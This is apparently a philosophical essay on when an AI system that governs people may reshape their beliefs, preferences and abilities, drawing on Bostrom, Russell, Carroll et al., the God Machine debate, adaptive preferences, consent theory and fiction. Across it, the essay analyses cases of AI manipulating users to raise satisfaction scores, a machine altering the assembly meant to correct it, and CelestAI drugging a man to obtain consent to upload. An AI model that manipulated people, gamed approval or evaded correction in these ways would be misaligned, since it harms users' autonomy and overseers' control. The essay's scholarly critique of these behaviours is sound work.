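# Value loading, consent and dependence when an AI system shapes the minds of the people it governs

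## What it means for an AI system to shape the people it governs

An AI system governs people when it sets the rules they live under, the options they have or the information they receive, whether or not the law gives it that authority. People give the system its values, and the system then changes some of what they believe, want and are able to do, perhaps over years. When they later judge how well it governs, they do so with minds it has partly shaped. Philosophers, AI researchers and novelists have all asked when an AI system should be allowed to change the people whose judgement it is supposed to answer to.

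Shaping is any lasting change that a system causes in a person's beliefs, preferences, values or mental abilities, whether or not anyone intended it. The term is neutral, since a good tutor shapes a pupil too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose its developers trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction. Soothing her worries scores better on that measure than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes them, and Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her first request, but a user survey taken afterwards would record only her later satisfaction, which is real.

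### Loading values that can move

Value loading means giving an AI system the values its designers intend it to act on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, lists several methods he considered. Programmers could write the values out by hand, breed artificial agents and keep the well-behaved ones, or train a system on rewards. They could let it learn values from experience, roughly as people seem to, or give it provisional values and replace them once it has the concepts to represent the intended ones.

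Bostrom (2014) argued in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* that programmers knew how to install values such as calculating digits of pi, but that these would probably not make a superintelligent machine safe. No one was close to being able to code values that might, such as coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer). In a talk excerpted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he hoped instead to have the machine use its intelligence to learn what people value, and to motivate it to do what it predicts they would approve of.

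Because people can change, a system that aims for their approval can raise it by governing better or, depending on whose approval counts and when, by producing people who approve more readily. A machine built to calculate pi has little reason to make people value pi, as long as they leave it running. Hand-written values are crude, but they stay the same when people change.

The design that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* has a similar gap. His machine has one objective, to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. But a governing system also changes people's behaviour, so the machine would alter the evidence it learns from. Russell lists this among the open problems and divides it into two questions, how to decide on behalf of a person whose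 preferences change over time, and how to ensure that AI systems gain nothing by making preferences easier to satisfy. Treating people's preferences as fixed does not remove that incentive. Carroll and colleagues use a formal model of changing preferences to argue that, under that assumption, standard training methods can reward influence that nobody asked for.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had overrated the difficulty of value loading. In a critique quoted at length in *Superintelligence 20*, he pointed out that a machine able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, and he saw no technical reason why it could not follow that standard itself. He suggested choosing some admirable people, now dead, and instructing the machine to do nothing that they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people because Bostrom would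 otherwise predict that the machine would manipulate their preferences.

The aside was a dig at Bostrom, but it shows that Davis's proposal works, if it works, because nobody can change the minds of the dead. One commenter on the guide replied that the machine could still rewrite the books in which it reads about them. The dead also cannot learn anything. Davis accepted that drawback, and said he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decides to consider the question for itself. His remedy comes close to what writers on AI call lock-in, a state that protects present values against later change, including change for good reasons.

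Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, read Bostrom's phrase differently in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He took the problem to be constructing superintelligences that want outcomes beneficial to intelligent life over the long run. On that reading, the goal stays the same when people's wishes change. But people still have to check whether the machine has achieved it, and those available to check are the ones it has been governing. Its influence on them could distort their judgment of the outcome, even though it doesn't change the goal.

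### How a system can change a mind

An AI system could change people through argument and information, the arrangement of their options, habit and reliance, or direct modification of the brain. It may use several of these methods at once. The distinction matters because the methods differ in how much they allow a person to notice the influence and challenge it.

The most familiar channel is argument and information. Someone asks an assistant whether a medicine is safe with alcohol and comes away believing something new. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to do so, but if it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want to see such material always. The main advantage of this channel is that people can in principle check reasons and claims. Selection is harder to check, since a system can mislead someone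 using only true statements by choosing which ones to show.

Arranging people's options is a less noticeable way to influence them than arguing with them. Behavioural scientists use the term choice architecture for the surroundings in which people choose, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a long telephone call to cancel. In Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the Machines that run the world economy don't argue with their opponents but arrange small economic setbacks that ease them out of positions of influence. People who practise this sort of influence defend it by saying that it only affects behaviour and leaves the options open. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) respond in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people often come to want what they have got used to doing, so a designer who changes what people do may also change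 what they want.

Habit and reliance come mostly from that feedback. A driver who has followed a navigation app for ten years may find that she can no longer cross her own city without it. Franklin and colleagues add that people on average prefer activities they find easy, so someone who loses a skill can also lose the liking for it. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), this has happened to nearly everyone. People live alone in underground rooms, the Machine supplies all they need, and they have come to find direct experience distasteful. When it breaks down, they die. The story contains no single message or decision that a citizen could have contested at the time. At its extreme, this channel produces dependence, a reliance that a person cannot end without serious loss of function, judgement or well-being.

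Direct modification changes the brain, or an uploaded mind running as software, without relying on persuasion or experience. A familiar example is an antidepressant, which a doctor prescribes and a patient can usually refuse. Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) describes a case without that choice. Robots built to serve people and guard them from harm take over every risky activity, then almost everything else. When their inventor tries to stop them and fails, they operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and convinced that his objections were a symptom of illness.

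Designing people before they exist differs from reshaping existing people because it changes no one. Parents who use a fertility clinic can already screen embryos for some inherited diseases. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state goes much further, starving the embryos of its lowest caste of oxygen and later conditioning the children to like the work that awaits them. Huxley's rulers are human, but the method doesn't depend on that. The workers had no earlier wishes for the state to override, so tests that compare a person with her former self, or check whether she agreed beforehand, can't be applied.

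### Beliefs, preferences, values, abilities

The concern depends on which part of a mind an AI system changes. When it changes a belief, the worry is error or deceit, because a belief is about how the world is and can be checked against it. For example, if an assistant persuades a million people that a safe vaccine is dangerous, that is a fault regardless of anyone's preferences.

Preferences have no independent standard for judging whether a change is an improvement. A preference ranks things by how much a person wants them, though Franklin and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any conscious or automatic process that produces liking or disliking. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, considers a person who prefers A to B until a machine causes her to prefer B. She is worse off by her old preference but better off by her new one. It is hard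 to see why anyone who prefers A would agree to the change, or what she could complain about afterwards.

Values need to be distinguished from preferences because technical writing blurs the two words. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* notes that people ordinarily use "values" to mean what they draw on to resolve moral dilemmas, while the technical term is close to utility and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". The ordinary sense is the useful one for people, because their values include the standards by which they criticise their own wants. For example, someone may notice a racist instinct in himself and wish he did not have it, which Franklin and colleagues call a meta-preference. A system that changes his values, rather than just what he wants for dinner, may replace the standards he uses to judge his own wants.

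The worry about abilities is different. A woman might keep all her convictions but lose the means to act on them, because she can no longer follow a legal notice, keep track of a long argument or do without the service she would like to protest against. An outside observer would struggle to distinguish this from a change in her convictions. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showing that, without some normative assumption, an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. So when people under a governing system stop complaining, we cannot tell from their silence whether they are content or have become worse at objecting. They may also have adjusted their wants to fit the options left to them, which philosophers call adaptive preference.

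### Who or what governs

The word "govern" covers three arrangements, and they do not all exist.

The sovereign machine, an AI system that holds final authority over a society, exists only in fiction as of 2026. Asimov's Machines come close to it, as do the Minds that look after the citizens of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from August 2026, lists piloting vehicles, making financial trades and regulating potentially dangerous industrial processes among the things AI systems do, and complains of a lack of regulatory systems. These tasks fall far short of holding authority over citizens.

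Platforms and assistants commonly decide what people see and some of what they can do, though no law made them governors. Russell's clearest example is the selection of content on social media. The algorithms typically optimise for clicks or something similar, and he argues that they therefore learn to make users' clicks more predictable instead of simply serving the tastes users already have. This is mainly an argument from incentives, and Russell says only that the effect may feed polarisation and extremism.

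No state is governed entirely by AI systems, but public offices already use automated scoring to help decide which tax returns and benefit claims get a closer look. Officials keep the legal power to overrule the result, but an official who always follows the score has given up that power in practice.

### What a story can prove

Sovereign machines exist only in novels, so much of the thinking about them has to use novels. Fiction can show that a rule permits an outcome. Take the rule that a change is acceptable if the changed person is glad of it. Williamson's inventor is glad of his operation, so anyone who finds it monstrous has to drop the rule or repair it. This holds even though such robots do not exist, because the rule was meant to cover every case. Fiction cannot show that an outcome is likely. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives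 the standard warning. A storyteller must follow a single line through the future and can never write "I don't know", so even the most diligent science fiction is no forecast. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one very detailed possibility out of a vast number with almost no evidence to single it out. Yudkowsky insists that the film is not even an example, since nothing in it happened. Moral verdicts on stories also need some care. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's case can be retold with the same mathematics so that the same influence looks desirable, which means a reader's horror may be a response to the details of the story.

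### Five views of when shaping is permissible

Consequentialists allow a system to change people if their lives go better for it, after accounting for the chance that the system is wrong about what makes a life better. Defenders of consent allow a change only when a competent person has agreed to it, knowing what it involves and free to refuse. Those most concerned with manipulation rule out trickery, hidden influence and pressure on people's weaknesses, because these stop people from directing their own lives by values that are in some sense theirs. A test of reflective endorsement permits changes that people would approve of after informed and careful thought, whether or not anyone has asked them. Writers concerned with power are suspicious of even welcome changes when they come from a system that could interfere with people at will and that nobody can check, a condition political philosophers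 call domination.

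## The case for shaping people towards better lives

Parents, schools, advertisers and neighbours usually shape a person for years before she can object. People who favour deliberate improvement argue that since something will shape minds anyway, a society can only choose between influence planned for people's benefit and influence that is either unplanned or planned for other purposes, such as selling products.

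The psychologist B. F. Skinner put this argument into a novel, *Walden Two* (1948), about a rural community of roughly a thousand people. Its founder, Frazier, uses experiments on behaviour to design everything in the community. Children of three or four get a lollipop coated in powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show, and they may eat it later in the day if they haven't licked it. They learn to put it out of sight and think about something else. The adults work about four hours a day and seem content. When a visiting philosopher says he would throw the science of behaviour into the sea and leave people free, Frazier replies that this would only hand control to salesmen, bullies and demagogues.

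Skinner made the same case without the fiction in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). He thought defenders of liberty had learned to recognise punishment and threats as control but had little to say about rewards, which control people just as well and leave them feeling free. He knew that a planner who uses rewards is therefore hard to resist. His safeguard was that the planner should belong to the group he controls and live with the results, as Frazier does. An AI system can't offer that safeguard, because it doesn't live under the conditions it sets for people.

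*Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* discusses a narrower form of the argument, the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle. Levy holds that we should judge whether a change to someone's brain is permissible by weighing its benefits and drawbacks, regardless of the kind of means used. The principle matters most in debates over moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve people's moral motives or conduct. The philosopher Thomas Douglas imagines a man who wishes he cared more about the global poor. The man sets his television to flash pictures of poverty too briefly for him to notice, and his sympathy grows. Douglas sees no important difference between this and a pill with the same effect.

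That man chose his own treatment, so his case is easy. Prisoners had no such choice when a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells pink, after studies suggested that the shade reduced aggression. Violent confrontations fell, though Oliver Genschow and colleagues found no such effect in a controlled test in 2015. Whether or not the paint works, few people would call it an assault on a prisoner's freedom, even though it bypasses his reasoning as thoroughly as a drug would.

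This answers the objection that deliberate influence is wrong simply because it is influence, but it doesn't show that planned and unplanned influence are equally safe. A girl whose church, school and older cousin disagree can compare their views. A single planner, especially one AI system operating across a whole country, could remove that disagreement along with the bad influences, and any mistake it made would reach everyone at once. Levy's principle can accommodate these dangers, because they are drawbacks of planned influence. But then the premise that something always shapes us settles very little, and the argument depends on who does the planning and what the plan contains.

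### The God Machine

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have worked out such a plan in some detail, and they think the matter is urgent. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that people now have the means to wipe out life on Earth, and that traditional moral education is probably not enough to stop someone from using them. They present a thought experiment in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012).

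The story is set in 2050, when scientists have modified human neurons so that a computer can detect when each cell fires and make it fire using light. A worldwide network carries the signals to the God Machine, a self-improving computer completed in 2045, which monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. It can alter any of these within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

The machine does nothing most of the time. A man who hates his business partner can resent him and picture him dead without any interference. The machine acts only when he has formed the intention to kill and is certain to go through with it, and then he "changes his mind" or forgets the idea. It would not stop him from lying to his partner about a lunch or having an affair, because Savulescu and Persson set the threshold at serious harm to a being that can feel. In their scenario, the machine rarely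 has to act by 2050, because drugs and other methods have made people so altruistic and fair-minded that hardly anyone intends serious harm.

Their claim that this takes away little freedom rests partly on an argument that Harry Frankfurt made in 1969. In an example of this kind, a woman weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. A device in her brain would have forced that decision if she had been about to decide otherwise, but it stayed idle. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, say that she deserves full credit because the device played no part in what she did. They say much the same of someone who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. If they are right, people who never try to murder anyone lose nothing that matters to their conduct.

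People who do try to murder someone lose some freedom. Persson and Savulescu accept that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, and that only a greater evil can justify it. They compare the machine to the law, which restricts everyone in a decent state without making them slaves. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because a person can break a law and take the punishment, whereas the machine removes the ability to do the act. They think the suffering of victims is bad enough to justify removing that ability. If moral learning requires mistakes, people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion.

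### Freedoms that nobody uses

The bioethicist John Harris, who supports most other kinds of human enhancement, finds the machine horrific. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) starts from a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and that closing the gap would also remove virtue: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He prefers the old methods of upbringing and education, which give people reasons to behave well and leave them able to behave badly.

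*Moral Blindness* (Harris 2016) counters the Frankfurt argument with examples of things people can lose without ever trying to use them. In one, officials secretly cancel your passport, and you happen never to travel. In another, a seriously ill man hoards painkillers so that he can end his life if it becomes unbearable. The machine swaps them for sugar pills, and he dies naturally without opening the bottle. In a third, the machine erases Harris's Italian while he sleeps. Harris thinks each of these people has suffered a loss, even though they behave exactly as they would have anyway.

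He seems right about that, and it weakens the claim that people who behave well lose nothing to the machine, but it doesn't show that they lose much. A passport and a foreign language are worth having, while the ability to torture a child is much harder to regret losing. Persson and Savulescu quote Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should need to know good and evil when that knowledge comes with so much suffering. The painkillers example is more troubling because people disagree deeply about whether suicide is wrong, and the machine's list of forbidden acts would have to either include it or leave it out.

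*Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* offers another reading of Harris, drawing on Aristotle, for whom a good life consists in exercising virtue and not merely possessing it. Under the God Machine, the business partner survives whatever the would-be killer decides, so nobody's decision to spare a life affects whether that life continues. Losing the chance to exercise virtue in this way is a more interesting loss than losing the opportunity to murder. But the paper raises two difficulties. Murderers and torturers also destroy their victims' chances of living a good life in Aristotle's sense. And prisons already take away people's power to act on bad decisions, so Harris would need to explain why it is worse to do this by intervening in the brain than by imprisoning people.

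### Stopping people and improving them

In the 2016 exchange, Persson and Savulescu wrote that the device in the Frankfurt case doesn't count as moral enhancement as they use the term, because it removes the person's ability to decide on wrongdoing without improving her motives. The God Machine works the same way. Harris took this as a retreat, pointing out that in 2008 they had called for a moral enhancement powerful enough to ensure that nobody used weapons of mass destruction, and had said that it should be compulsory. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, disagrees with Harris about the history, saying that Savulescu and Persson had taken care since 2012 to describe the machine only as a means of intervention.

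The distinction matters either way. *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008) requires that an enhancement can be expected to leave a person with better motives than he would otherwise have had. The man who forgot his murder plan may hate his partner as much as ever. If so, the machine has made him harmless for now without improving his motives, and it will have to stop him again. A defence of the machine is therefore a defence of very effective crime prevention. It depends entirely on the benefit to victims and does not support the idea that shaping people improves them.

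The improvement in the story comes from the treatments that made the population altruistic. Savulescu and Persson illustrate these with John, an Oxford mathematician who walks past the same beggar every day and looks away. He starts taking a drug that helps him imagine other people's suffering more vividly, and one day he gives her an apple instead of money, which he thinks she would use unwisely. John still weighs reasons and acts on them, and he could still walk past. Douglas argues in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a 2013 reply to Harris, that a drug that implants a powerful urge to give to charity might restrict someone's freedom to be immoral, but a drug that weakens a bias, or a temptation to act against their own sincere judgement, need not. Harris's objection is weakest against this second kind of drug.

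No one has such a drug. The candidates that Savulescu and Persson discussed in 2012 have awkward side effects, which they acknowledge. In one experiment, people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin entrusted more money to a partner in a game, though Carolyn Declerck and colleagues failed to find this effect when they repeated the study in 2020. In another experiment, people on oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own to save a group, while people on a placebo showed no clear difference. The antidepressant citalopram made people share money more fairly. But drugs of that type raise serotonin, and lowering serotonin made people more likely to refuse unfair offers. The drugs may therefore make their users easier to exploit, which a government that wanted a cooperative population might welcome.

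### Whose morality goes into the machine?

Robert Sparrow's main objection is that nobody can make people "more moral" without first deciding what morality is. A consequentialist may be satisfied with a chemical that makes people kinder to one another. *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (Sparrow, 2013) remarks that beer and ecstasy would sometimes qualify as moral enhancers by that standard. Many Kantians and virtue ethicists would want people to act for the right reasons. A state that runs a moral enhancement programme must decide how much altruism matters compared with justice or freedom from bias, and it then imposes its answer on citizens who would have chosen another. Majority support doesn't remove this problem, and the programme may lack that support anyway, since its premise is that ordinary people's morals aren't good enough. Sparrow adds that it is odd to trust people with this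 technology if they are too flawed to handle other dangerous ones.

The objection is weaker against the God Machine in particular, because hardly anyone defends murder, torture or rape. It doesn't go away completely, since people who agree that murder is wrong still disagree about whether abortion, assisted dying or a drone strike is murder, and the machine needs an answer before it can act.

Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of forbidden acts and add to it when some borderline act becomes common. They then add a restriction. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, should stay on the list forever, and others should be permitted forever. If members of the assembly were about to vote to move one of these, the machine should alter their decision. Their justification is that democracies make terrible mistakes, and they give the example of Hitler's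 election in 1933. (President Hindenburg in fact appointed him chancellor, and his party never won a majority in a free election, but voters can certainly choose badly.)

This gives the machine control over the people who are supposed to check it. Suppose its designers put the wrong act on the permanent list, and voters noticed and elected an assembly to fix it. On the morning of the vote, the members would lose interest, each believing they had reconsidered. The safeguard would protect the list from change whether or not the list was right. Anyone who believes that moral knowledge has improved over the past three centuries has a reason to fear this kind of lock-in.

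Sparrow also rejects the parity argument. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he says that a teacher addresses someone who might answer back, and owes her reasons even if she is too young to ask for them. Someone who alters her brain treats her as an object, and the only question left is whether the treatment works. Sparrow thinks this difference affects her freedom even if both methods leave her brain in exactly the same state. The argument has some merit, although a good deal of moral education doesn't treat children as people who are owed reasons either. Sparrow concedes in a note that Habermas may overlook how much of it is brute conditioning. Skinner's lollipops are a good example, because they train self-control in children who can't yet discuss it. They are fairly easy to accept because the children grow up able to question the training, and their parents can stop it. Sparrow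 also objects that people under such a machine are at its mercy even while it does nothing. That objection is about domination, and would apply even to a machine with perfect morals.

These objections don't defeat a modest version of the case. Preventing grave harm to others can justify removing an ability that nobody has a good claim to, provided the list of harms is short, nearly everyone accepts it and people remain able to correct it. The God Machine fails the last condition. Treatments that help people act on their own considered judgement are also hard to fault, if anyone ever develops them. Neither conclusion settles whether a governing system may reshape people who threaten nobody, purely to improve their own lives.

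### Getting what you want by wanting less

The best-known picture of that is Huxley's *Brave New World*. Nurses place books and roses in front of lower-caste infants, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks until they hate both. As adults they have steady work, plenty of sex and a pleasant drug, soma. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who run the world, defends the arrangement by arguing that people are happy because they get what they want and never want what they can't get.

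Mond cites an experiment to support this. The state once settled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the highest caste and let them manage their own affairs. None of them would accept the dull jobs, and within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 were dead, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Huxley made up the result, and even inside the novel it shows only that people bred for leadership are unsuited to factory work. But Mond's position is consistent. If a good life means having your wants satisfied, his society has produced more good lives than any other in history.

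Critics of that measure point to adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's book about them, *Sour Grapes* (1983), takes its title from the fable in which a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes without choosing to or noticing the change, and Elster contrasts this with the deliberate efforts of a Stoic or a Buddhist to give up desires that cause suffering. He asks why anyone designing a just society should give weight to wants that grew out of the restrictions being examined.

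In a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, and the economist Amartya Sen concluded that they had learned not to regard their own poor health as worth reporting. The survey doesn't prove this without a medical examination of the same people, but it is hard to believe that the widows were that much healthier. Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh had no clean water and too little food, but they did not consider themselves malnourished before a government programme reached them. Afterwards they were much more discontented, and most readers will think this was progress.

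A governing system could produce adaptive preferences on purpose. Suppose a hospital cleaner has ten wants. The system already meets four: regular meals, a dry flat, a television and Sundays off. It doesn't meet the other six: a doctor nearby, a nursing course, a safer street, a say over her shifts, a visit to her sister abroad and a house by the sea. The system can either meet the first five of these or delete them from her mind.

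| What the system does | Wants | Met | Unmet | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Meets five more | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Deletes five unmet wants | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Deletes all six unmet wants | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Either way her satisfaction rate at least doubles. After the five deletions she has exactly what she had before, and her back still hurts, but on this measure her life has gone from poor to very good. Meeting five wants scores ten points higher than deleting five, but clinics and nursing courses are expensive, and a system that can edit minds cheaply would delete the sixth want as well and reach a perfect score. Each deletion also raises the rate by more than the one before. The first adds only about four points, as the rate goes from four in ten to four in nine, but the fifth adds thirteen and the sixth adds twenty, while each want met adds ten.

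Changing the formula doesn't help much. If the system minimises the number of unmet wants, meeting five and deleting five score the same, because both leave one unmet. If it maximises the number of met wants, deletion gains nothing, but the system can raise its score by planting new wants that are easy to satisfy. If it gives the cleaner ten harmless cravings and supplies them all, she has fourteen met wants, more than the nine she would have had with a doctor and a nursing course. Derek Parfit used a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which someone makes you addicted to a drug that brings no pleasure and then guarantees you a free supply for life. Few people would think this made you better off.

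### What is good for people whether or not they want it

The obvious remedy is to stop judging well-being by whether people get what they want. Objective accounts of well-being hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they don't desire them. On such an account, the cleaner still needs a doctor even after the wish for one has been deleted. Huxley's workers are also badly off, because the state took away much of their intelligence before they were born.

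This view faces two difficulties. The first is that, as the philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1986, something can hardly be good for a person if it has no appeal to her at all. A cleaner who has lost her wish to study may get nothing out of a nursing course. The second is Sparrow's problem again, since somebody has to write the list of goods. Nussbaum tries to keep the list modest. Hers has ten items, and she asks governments to secure people's ability to enjoy them, while leaving people free not to use it. Someone who fasts, for example, still has access to food. Her approach works well against a ruler who takes options away, but it is harder to apply to a system that leaves every clinic open and removes the desire to visit them. To object to that system, she would have to appeal to another item on her list, practical reason, which includes being able to form your own idea of a good life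 and think critically about it.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) offers a more cautious way to use an objective standard. She treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and is one the person might be persuaded to give up after examining it and living in better conditions. Khader warns against assuming that such people can't think for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the best food may have correctly judged that she depends on his goodwill. Outsiders who want to help should therefore improve her situation and discuss it with her, and be ready to learn that they have misunderstood it.

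Khader was writing about development workers, but her approach also rules out an AI system raising the widows' low expectations by editing their minds. The system would probably be right about their health, but the widows would have had no chance to correct it. Her approach helps less with Huxley's lowest caste. No improvement in conditions would restore what the lack of oxygen destroyed, and it is doubtful that anyone could persuade its members to want something else. Their contentment might not even be suspect by Khader's definition. The state wronged them by damaging their brains before they had any preferences, and calling that a wrong requires a view about what human beings ought to be able to do.

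### A world without violence

*Brave New World* is easy to reject because the state harms its workers and gives them very little in return. Stanisław Lem's novel *Return from the Stars* (1961) is a harder case. The astronaut Hal Bregg comes home after ten years in space and finds that 127 years have passed on Earth. Doctors have introduced betrization, a treatment in early childhood that removes the capacity for violence, and it has ended murder and war. Treated people can hardly bring themselves to imagine killing anyone.

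The same treatment has made people unwilling to take risks. They leave dangerous work to robots, have lost interest in sending anyone to the stars, and think Bregg's voyage, on which friends of his died, was a waste. They are kind to him and slightly afraid of him. He finds their world comfortable and rather dull, falls in love with a woman from it, and stays behind when some of his old crewmates prepare to leave again.

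The argument from victims strongly supports betrization. If a treatment ended war, giving up a few expeditions would matter little by comparison, and the treated people don't regret it. But courage harms nobody, and the doctors removed it only because they couldn't remove violence by itself. Harris expected this sort of difficulty with real treatments. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson, he argued that loving people involves a strong aversion to anyone who tortures them, and he doubted that any intervention could weaken only the aversions we would be better off without. The oxytocin results also suggest this, though they may not be reliable.

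It is unclear who could judge whether the exchange was worth it. Bregg feels the loss, but he chose to spend ten years in a spaceship, and his values come from the violent century he was born in. The treated people feel no loss, but they would feel none even if they had lost something important. Historians could still compare the murder statistics, which overwhelmingly favour the treatment. To assess what was lost, they would have to rely on the few remaining people who, like Bregg, grew up before the treatment existed.

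## Consent as the condition for changing a mind

Nobody asked Lem's children whether they wanted betrization, or Huxley's infants whether they wanted the sirens and electric shocks. Many readers would say that the lack of consent is what wronged them, whatever the results. On their view, any change to a mind, however drastic, is permissible if the person validly consents to it. This avoids Sparrow's problem of who decides what is good for people. A woman who wants a drug to make her more generous or less ambitious doesn't need anyone else to confirm that she will be better off.

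Liberals have long held this view. "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859). Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to exceed ordinary human limits, apply the principle to technological changes to body and mind. Anders Sandberg argued in 2001 for "morphological freedom", a right to alter one's own body that includes a right to leave it alone. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 427*, summarises a hopeful vision of superintelligence that relies on the same principle, in which people can merge with machines and leave the planet, upload themselves, or stay on Earth unaugmented, while machines watch over all of them.

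As an exception to his own rule, Mill thought nobody could sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that gave his choices their authority. By the same reasoning, a person couldn't validly agree to a change to her mind that left her unable to refuse the next one.

### What doctors mean by consent

Medicine has the most developed account of consent, partly because doctors violated it so seriously. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied several hundred Black men in Alabama with syphilis without treating the disease, and told them they were receiving care for "bad blood".

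Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp analyse the usual conditions for informed consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). The patient must be competent to make this particular decision; someone with a high fever may be competent to choose her lunch but not to refuse dialysis. The doctor must disclose what the treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives. The patient must understand this information; a man who nods along in a language he half knows does not. The decision must also be voluntary, meaning that no one else controls it. Faden and Beauchamp hold that threats the patient can't resist always control her decision, honest persuasion never does, and manipulation sometimes does.

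They also distinguish two senses of consent. One is real authorisation, in which a person understands what she is agreeing to and freely permits it. The other is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the correct form. A hospital can collect that signature from a terrified patient who has understood nothing. The distinction matters for AI systems because it is much easier to program a check for a signature or a spoken word than a check for understanding or freedom.

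### The AI that needs a yes

In Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a work of *My Little Pony* fan fiction, a games studio builds an AI to run an online world of ponies and gives it one goal, to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. The AI, which readers call CelestAI, learns to upload human minds into the game permanently, destroying their bodies. It may not upload or alter anyone who hasn't agreed in speech or writing. According to TV Tropes, the agreement need not be informed, and repeating the right words is enough.

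The rule soon fails to ensure that the person consenting is competent to do so. Lars, who works for the studio, dislikes the ponies and has no wish to become one. He visits one of the centres where people try out the game and gets drunk on a single virtual beer. The story suggests that CelestAI put a large dose of alcohol into his blood before asking him to upload. A surgeon who drugged a patient before asking for consent would lose her licence. A girl called Rachel, whose mother abuses her, runs away to a centre and becomes a pegasus. She has far better reasons than Lars and may well be safer as a pegasus, but a court would hardly accept a frightened child's word as consent to the permanent loss of her body.

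Disclosure also fails, though less obviously, because CelestAI chooses what to mention. It rarely lies outright, since people who caught it lying would stop trusting it. When someone uploads to Equestria, CelestAI adjusts their mind so that they can walk on four legs, know how ponies behave towards one another and find other ponies attractive. Under CelestAI's rule, agreeing to live in Equestria counts as consent to all these changes.

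Voluntariness is the hardest condition to judge, as Lars's case shows. After a wretched first month as a pony, he learns that CelestAI could have altered him to enjoy it. It hadn't offered at the start because he would have refused. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it did. He asks for the modification and has a very good time from then on.

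By the end of the month Lars is sober, knows what he is asking for, and hasn't been threatened. People often make decisions because they are miserable. A man who has failed at five diets may ask for a drug that reduces his appetite, and his doctor would be wrong to call his request invalid for that reason. But CelestAI controlled nearly everything about Lars's month. A doctor who has morphine but lets her patient suffer until he begs for the operation she prefers can't claim his sincere request as permission, because she owed him the morphine anyway. Likewise, if CelestAI could have made a world that the old Lars enjoyed, it owed him an attempt at that before accepting his request. If no world of ponies could have pleased him, he learned something true that month and his consent looks better, although it doesn't repair the consent he gave earlier while drunk.

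### When everyone else has left

Each upload can also give the people left behind more reason to follow, without CelestAI having to say anything to them. The first people to upload are often dying and have little to lose. Then people in dull but essential jobs begin to go. Suppose a town needs six nurses and has ten. The first four can leave without much harm, but losing the fifth makes the hospital unsafe and gives her former patients a new reason to upload. Each nurse may have validly consented to her own upload, but nobody asked the patients. Before he uploads, Lars complains that the money he earns from the game is becoming worthless because fewer people are left to sell him anything. *Always Say No*, a sequel by another writer, Defoloce, begins when this process is nearly complete. According to the summary on TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page, civilisation has all but collapsed,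 and CelestAI recruits a former soldier to reach the people who are now willing to upload.

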